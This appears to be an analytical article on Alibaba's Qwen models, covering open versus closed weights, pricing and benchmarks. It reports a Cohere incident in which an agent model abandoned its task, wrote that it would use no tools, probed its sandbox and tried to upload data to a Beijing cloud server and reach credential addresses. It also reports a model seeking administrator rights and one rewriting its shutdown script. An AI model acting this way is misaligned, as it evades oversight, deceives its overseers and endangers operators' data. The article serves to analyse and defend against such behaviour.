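*Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a post by the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes an October 2026 incident that bears on both inspection and privacy. The post challenges the common assumption that data can't leave a company that runs a model on its own servers.

Cohere ran Flash-Next as an agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment without internet access. The tasks came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests whether agents can do a security analyst's job. In one of them, the model had to write a rule for detecting malicious software that someone downloads into a temporary folder and then runs. According to KIberblick and Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model did something else:

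1. In its written reasoning, it announced that it wouldn't use any tools. The reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place.
2. It listed the files in the temporary folder and checked which programs for transferring files the machine had.
3. It read the settings that the machine uses to find internet addresses.
4. It tried to upload a short test text to a storage location on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and to check whether the upload had worked.

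The sandbox blocked the upload. When Cohere reran the task, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere estimates that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. If the rate is the same in ordinary use, a service whose agents take 10 million steps a week could see up to 100 such attempts in that time.

To look for a cause, Cohere then had the model complete the beginning of its own network command hundreds of times. Between 23% and 36% of the completions contained an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials. When the command also included an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most frequent of these addresses belonged to Alibaba.

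These percentages show which address the model picks once someone has started a network command for it, so they aren't comparable with the one in 100,000 figure. If 23% of such commands led to a watchlist address in normal use, the model would have to start a network command in fewer than one in 23,000 calls for the total to stay below one in 100,000. The follow-up test therefore doesn't show that the original behaviour is any more common.

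KIberblick summarises objections from security specialists whom VentureBeat consulted. Cohere published only one full record of the behaviour, and it ends before the result of the upload. The 64 addresses in the follow-up test included placeholders and some belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. VentureBeat looked for the storage location in Beijing and found that it didn't exist, though it may have existed earlier. Nobody ran other models in the same environment, so it's unclear whether the behaviour is specific to Qwen.

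Cohere also has a commercial interest in the result. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) points out that Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments and competes with open models such as Qwen. In the same post, Cohere calls on governments to set conditions on where models come from. Its co-founder Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", which goes beyond the evidence because the published record comes from one model.

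AsiaOne reported that Alibaba was not available for comment when the story broke, and KIberblick reported the next day that the company still hadn't responded to VentureBeat or The Register.

Cohere can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a remnant of training, though a remnant is more likely. Companies train agents in large numbers of simulated computers, and Alibaba presumably runs its own on Alibaba Cloud. If the model often had to save results to cloud storage there, it may occasionally repeat the routine outside training. This would explain why it sent a meaningless test text and why the storage location no longer existed. The task may also have contributed, because it was about file transfers and temporary folders, and the model may have begun to do what it was supposed to detect.

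These details fit a deliberate design less well. Someone who wanted to steal data would more likely choose a working address and a reliable trigger, but the same prompt produced normal behaviour the second time. This does not rule out a hidden function elsewhere in the model.

Closed models have also reached systems they shouldn't have during tests. OpenAI describes a July 2026 test in which its models had to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated network. The testing company, Irregular, had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, and one model broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. That model was still doing its assigned task, though against the wrong target, whereas Flash-Next abandoned its task. Both cases show that an agent's network access needs to be restricted by controls outside the agent.

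The origin of the behaviour therefore makes little practical difference to people who run Qwen models. KIberblick advises blocking all outgoing connections that a task doesn't need, including those to the internal address for access keys, and logging blocked commands. In a separate test, Flash-Next also tried to gain administrator rights in a restricted part of the system, so the agent shouldn't be able to change these settings. Reading the model's reasoning is no substitute for these restrictions, since Flash-Next had written that it wouldn't use tools. Flash-Next can't upload anything if it runs as a plain chat model without tools or network access.

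Cohere's findings predate Qwen4-35B-A3B by more than five weeks. The new model may have trained in similar environments, so it would be sensible to run the same test on it. Anyone with suitable hardware can do so, because the model's weights are open and Cohere published the test script.

### Safety training in Qwen4-Max and the open model

Alibaba put more emphasis on safety when it launched Qwen4-Max three weeks after Cohere's post. Stan reports that Alibaba kept training data for defensive security work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data meant to improve the model's skill at attacks. Stan also reports that the company added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

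Reports on the launch of Qwen4-35B-A3B describe training for office work and visual code, but they don't attribute either safety measure to it. The two models share an architecture, but that determines how a model computes, not what it has learned. Alibaba may well have used some of the same data and methods for both. If so, it would be useful to know which ones, because some would remain more effective than others after the weights are released.

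Safety training against weapons risks works mainly by teaching a model to refuse. This is useful in Qwen4-Max, which users can reach only through Alibaba's service, but the Qwen3.8-27B case suggests that it might last only a day in an open model. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that leaving out data on attacks would hold up better, though that study concerned biology and removed the material from the start of training. Stan's report doesn't specify at which stage Alibaba removed its data. Filtering is also likely to work less well for hacking than for a narrow subject such as biological weapons, because much general knowledge of programming and security flaws is useful for both defence and attack.

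## Why the small model is open and Qwen4-Max is closed

Anyone can download Qwen4-35B-A3B, but using Qwen4-Max requires sending prompts to Alibaba. In August, Alibaba released the weights of a flagship as large as Qwen4-Max, so size alone doesn't explain why Qwen4-Max is closed.

### What Qwen4-Max offers and costs

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters in its main model and uses 71 billion of them for each token. Its n-gram table adds 328 billion. Stan reports that developers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The model also runs in Alibaba's own apps for chat, office work and programming.

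These prices are 25 times those of the hosted Qwen4-35B-A3B for input and 12.5 times for output. The heavy user from the earlier example, with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens a day, would pay $19.50 a day instead of $0.96, before any discount for reused input.

Qwen4-Max is still cheaper than its predecessor. Alibaba cut the input price by 25%, according to 박정환, so Qwen3.8-Max cost $2.00 per million tokens. The discount for reused input also grew. In China, reused input now costs as little as 0.5 yuan per million tokens, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. The August price was 1.5 yuan, according to 祝 (2026) in *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*.

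On Work360, Alibaba's own test of professional work, the average cost of a task fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. Lower prices account for more of this saving than the model's efficiency does. Qwen4-Max used 24% to 35% fewer tokens per task, depending on the reasoning effort. At the old prices, a 35% reduction would have lowered the cost only to $2.88. To reach $1.67, the average price per token must also have fallen by 42%, or by about 50% if the model used only 24% fewer tokens. The average price per token fell by more than 25% probably because agents resend the same text many times, and the price of reused input fell the most.

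The token savings were larger in command-line work. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a reduction of up to 49% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### How far the open model trails it

DeepSWE v1.1 allows the most direct comparison, because Alibaba reports a score on the same version for both models. Qwen4-Max completed 75.7% of the tasks and Qwen4-35B-A3B completed 61.8%. The difference in programming ability may be larger than these scores suggest, because DeepSWE is the test on which the small model did surprisingly well.

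The Terminal-Bench scores can't be compared this way because Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on version 4.0 and the small model scored 21.2 on version 4.1. Some of that gap could come from changes to the test.

Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's launch post, by 박정환's count, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led on the other twelve. On DeepSWE, it beat Opus 5.5, which scored 74.2, by one or two points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it was well behind both Opus 5.5 (59.6) and Kimi K3.1 (67.2).

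On Work360, which covers 721 specialised fields, Qwen4-Max scored 52.69. 凤凰网 says this is more than 10% better than Qwen3.8-Max, which must therefore have scored about 48. Alibaba also reports that, at a car manufacturer, the model cut the human time needed to program the machining of a part from 475 minutes to 24. In another project, Alibaba says, it worked unsupervised for 48 hours, screened 2.7 million candidate molecules and arrived at a new coolant, which was then made and tested. Alibaba chose these cases itself, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of how often it succeeds.

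### The August release

于's *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* (2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 and promised to release the weights the following week. Alibaba released them late on August 12 under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) describes this as Alibaba's first release of weights for a Max-class model.

Alibaba built the hosted Qwen3.8-Max on the open weights but added features for commercial use. On September 2, it released an upgraded hosted version with more post-training for coding, as TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) reports. The open weights released in August don't include this training.

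Before August, Max models were closed. Alibaba sold Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, only as hosted services, but released the weights of many smaller models from the same generations. Stan's contrast between Qwen4-Max and "earlier Qwen flagships" holds for Qwen3.8-Max and for the 397-billion-parameter model that led the Qwen3.5 generation, but not for the Max line as a whole. By closing Qwen4-Max, Alibaba returned to its older practice after opening a Max model once.

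Alibaba didn't explain in its launch post why the small model is open and Qwen4-Max is closed. 박정환 notes that the company didn't mention releasing Max's weights there, only that smaller models would follow. Any explanation of its motives is therefore an inference. A good one has to account for why Alibaba treats the large model differently from the small one, and why it treats Qwen4-Max differently from a model of the same size three months earlier.

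### Revenue and developers

The most obvious motive is revenue. A company that trains a model has to recover the cost of training, while a company that only hosts it doesn't. In an example with invented figures, processing a million tokens costs $1.00 and Alibaba has to add $0.50 to pay for training. If the weights are open, another host can charge $1.10 and still make a profit, so Alibaba has to match that price or lose customers. With closed weights, Alibaba has no competitor selling the same model.

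This explains well why the small model is open and Qwen4-Max is closed. Alibaba loses $0.96 a day if the heavy user described above runs the small model at home, and $19.50 a day if that user buys Qwen4-Max from another host. The recent price cut doesn't contradict this explanation, because a company with no rival hosts for its model can lower its price to compete with other models and still keep a margin.

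Revenue explains the change since August less well, because other hosts could already undercut Alibaba then. Alibaba could also have limited this competition with a custom licence like Qwen2.5-72B's, while leaving the weights open to researchers. It also rents out processors, so it earns something even when its cloud customers run an open model themselves.

Competition from rival hosts may have become more costly to Alibaba by November. Qwen4-Max uses a quarter fewer active parameters than its predecessor, which would make it cheaper for rivals to run as well. Alibaba had also had three months to see how open weights affected sales of Qwen3.8-Max. If it lost many customers, that would explain the switch to closed weights, but only its internal sales figures could show whether it did.

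Small open models may also bring in paying customers. A developer can try Qwen4-35B-A3B for free, build an agent around it and later send the hardest tasks to Qwen4-Max. Alibaba supports this kind of use with free software. Deutscher reports that the company has open-sourced a plugin that lets Qwen4-Max quickly produce a first draft and then improve it as the user comments. In Alibaba's example, the model produced 14 successive versions of a website for physics lessons.

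People downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next three million times in two months, which shows that open models reach many people, but download counts don't measure how many of them later paid for a larger model. This motive also explains only why Alibaba opens its small models, not why it keeps its flagship closed, since an open flagship would attract developers too, and probably more attention.

### Copying and safety

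Preventing competitors from copying the architecture is a weak explanation for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba described the main parts in its August report on Flash-Next, and anyone can now study a working example in the weights and code of Qwen4-35B-A3B. Closing the large model hides little of its design except the exact dimensions.

Competitors could learn more from Qwen4-Max's weights than from the hosted model. One way is distillation, in which a company trains its own model to imitate a better one. A hosted model normally returns only the tokens it picked. After "The train to New York was", it might return "late". Someone with the weights can see the probability of every possible next token, such as about 60% for "late" and 40% for "full", which is much more to learn from. They can also generate as many examples as their hardware allows, whereas Alibaba can block a suspicious account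 on the hosted model. A competitor could also skip distillation and build its own product by training Qwen4-Max further.

Preventing copying is therefore a plausible reason to close a strong model and open a weak one, because competitors gain little from imitating a model weaker than their own. But competitors could use Qwen3.8-Max in the same ways, so this reason holds only if Alibaba thinks Qwen4-Max is more worth protecting. Qwen4-Max's lower error in predicting text before post-training gives some support to that view, though at least one rival still beats it on most of the published benchmarks.

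Safety may be another motive. Alibaba keeps control of a model it hosts, and it launched Qwen4-Max with new safety measures three weeks after Cohere's report on Flash-Next's attempted upload.

However, Alibaba hasn't connected its safety measures to the decision about the weights, and it hasn't named a level of ability above which it would keep a model closed. Its measures, such as removing training data on attacks, would make the model safer to release. Closing the weights also wouldn't prevent the behaviour that Cohere found. An agent that uses a hosted model still runs its commands on the customer's machine, so the same unwanted upload could happen, and outsiders would have fewer ways to investigate it.

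### Whether the model is too large to share

Some might argue that opening Qwen4-Max would be pointless because almost nobody could run it. At 4.5 bits per weight, the main model takes 1,350 GB, so it needs at least ten H200 processors with 141 GB each. Ten would leave only 60 GB for the cache and everything else. The n-gram table takes another 185 GB, but it can sit in the servers' ordinary memory.

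This rules out almost all private users, but not companies. If an H200 costs $3 an hour to rent, ten of them cost $720 a day, which is what 37 heavy users would pay Alibaba. A mid-sized company could therefore break even if the machines could handle the demand. Hosting companies could sell access to everyone else.

The August release weakens the argument further. Qwen3.8-Max has more active parameters than Qwen4-Max and needs about a third more computation per token, but Alibaba released it anyway. Moonshot had released the even larger Kimi K3 the month before. Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 was the largest open model in the world.

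Revenue and protecting the trained model are the best explanations, because both give Alibaba a reason to keep its most valuable model closed and give away a cheap one. Neither alone explains what changed after August. If Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max once a successor is on sale, the motive was probably commercial. If it opens the model after outside safety tests, as MiniMax plans to do with its own flagship, safety probably mattered more than the evidence so far suggests.

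### What other developers do with their largest models

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed isn't part of a general retreat from open weights. The table shows how five other developers were handling the weights of large models in early December 2026.

| Developer | Model | Main or total parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Closed |
| MiniMax | M4 | 2.74 trillion | Promised after safety tests |
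| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Open |
| DeepSeek | Future models | not announced | Open if they meet safety conditions |
| Mistral | Large 4 | about 1 trillion | Open |
| Amazon | Ergo | not given | Open |

Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably downloadable too, because Alibaba measured how well it predicts a fixed set of texts. That measurement requires the probability of every token in the texts, which hosted services rarely provide.

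Mistral, a French company, released the weights of Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported that month. Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. The Rundown AI reported that month that Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese open models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon, like Alibaba, is a cloud company, so it can earn money from customers who run an open model on its servers. Neither Large 4 nor Ergo is among the strongest models in the world, so their developers have less to lose by releasing the weights.

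MiniMax is a closer parallel. It launched M4 on December 3, at first with no licence or release date for the weights. MiniMax (2026) places the model at the frontier "of both Chinese and open-source models", although nobody could download it yet. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, the company will release the weights once its own staff and outsiders have finished safety tests, which it hopes will happen within weeks. 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) also reports a release some weeks after the launch.

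TrustList adds that MiniMax has reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and will give a separate Cyber edition only to approved research institutions. Once users have the weights, they may be able to restore some of these abilities by retraining the model, depending on how MiniMax reduced them.

The delay also helps MiniMax commercially, since it is the only seller until the weights come out. Alibaba had a similar head start of nine days in August. M4 costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, so the heavy user would pay $11.10 a day, compared with $19.50 for Qwen4-Max. If MiniMax releases the weights as promised, cheap hosts of a similarly large model will compete with Alibaba, which will limit how much revenue Alibaba can protect by keeping Qwen4-Max closed.

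### DeepSeek's safety conditions

DeepSeek has published the most explicit rules for releasing the weights of its future models. It set them out on December 3, the day before Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B. The rules cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that are available only as services.

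Suppose that in a test of cyberattack skills the strongest open model scores 60 and the leading hosted model 80. A new DeepSeek model would then fall into one of three tiers:

| Score | Tier | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | L1 | The usual safety tests |
| 60 to 79 | L2 | Further risk analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| 80 or more | L3 | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's limits |

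The scores are invented, and DeepSeek can base its assessment on more than one test. A model can also be in different tiers for different risks.

A model that DeepSeek has approved for its hosted service needs separate approval before anyone can download it. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the protective filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the weights. If DeepSeek plans to open a model, it therefore tests the model without these filters.

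In a recent test, the outside evaluator Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters on and 40% with them off, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). The lower figure would have been a poor guide for users of the downloaded model.

For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers protective measures that still work after release and considers releasing the model in stages (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

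The tiers are based on the idea that a new open model adds little risk if people can already download a more dangerous one. But this makes the rule depend on the least cautious developer. If another company releases a model that scores 75 in the example, DeepSeek can open anything below 75 as L1. The threshold can rise but hardly ever fall, because nobody can recall weights already in circulation. DeepSeek partly accounts for this by also recording a model's contribution to cumulative risk in its assessments.

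Outsiders may find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek applies the rules. DeepSeek documents the safety margin for L3 models internally, and 程 notes that measuring such a margin is still an unsolved problem. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. 刘 points out that voluntary commitments may not hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

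DeepSeek's rules also offer a rough test of the safety explanation for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Qwen4-Max scored 19 points lower than Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line skill. If Kimi K3.1's weights are open and command-line skill is a fair guide to hacking ability, Qwen4-Max would be in the lowest tier for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's rules would allow its release after the usual tests. Terminal-Bench doesn't measure attacks directly, and Qwen4-Max could be in a higher tier for one of the other risks. Still, nothing in its published scores suggests that it would be unusually dangerous among open models.

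### What users and researchers gain and lose

Most individuals lose little from Qwen4-Max being closed, because they couldn't have run it anyway. They get a small model of the same generation that fits on a home computer, and they can still rent the large one. They do lose the choice between competing hosts, which might have offered lower prices or servers in another country.

Companies with their own servers lose more, because Qwen4-Max doesn't offer them the privacy and control of a downloaded model. The best open model from Alibaba's flagship line is still Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Judging by the Work360 scores, it is about 10% behind Qwen4-Max and needs more tokens for the same work.

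Researchers can test Qwen4-Max without its weights, even for rare behaviour. If it misbehaved in one of every 100,000 calls, the upper limit that Cohere estimated for Flash-Next, a researcher would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If each call used 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the test would cost about $5,200.

Finding the cause would be harder. In Cohere's follow-up test, the model had to complete the beginning of its own network command, which is possible with a hosted model only if the service allows such prompts. Researchers can't examine the hosted model's internal vectors or switch off its n-gram table to see which abilities depend on it. They also can't check Alibaba's pre-training results for Qwen4-Max or be certain that a later test uses exactly the same model.

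Qwen4-35B-A3B partly makes up for this. Researchers can use it to study how sparse attention, the gated residual and the n-gram table work together, at a small fraction of the cost. What they learn about the architecture may well apply to Qwen4-Max. Findings about behaviour are less likely to apply, because the two models differ greatly in size and may have had different safety training.

### What Alibaba has promised to open next

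According to 박정환, Alibaba wrote in the Qwen4-Max launch post that the smaller models it plans to open come from the same lineage as Max and use the same generation of training methods. Alibaba gave no sizes or dates. Qwen4-35B-A3B followed 18 days later.

The next releases could include a successor to the dense Qwen3.8-27B or a full Qwen4 version of Flash-Next, but both are guesses based on the previous generation. The promise doesn't cover Qwen4-Max. In August, by contrast, Alibaba announced the release of its flagship's weights on launch day.
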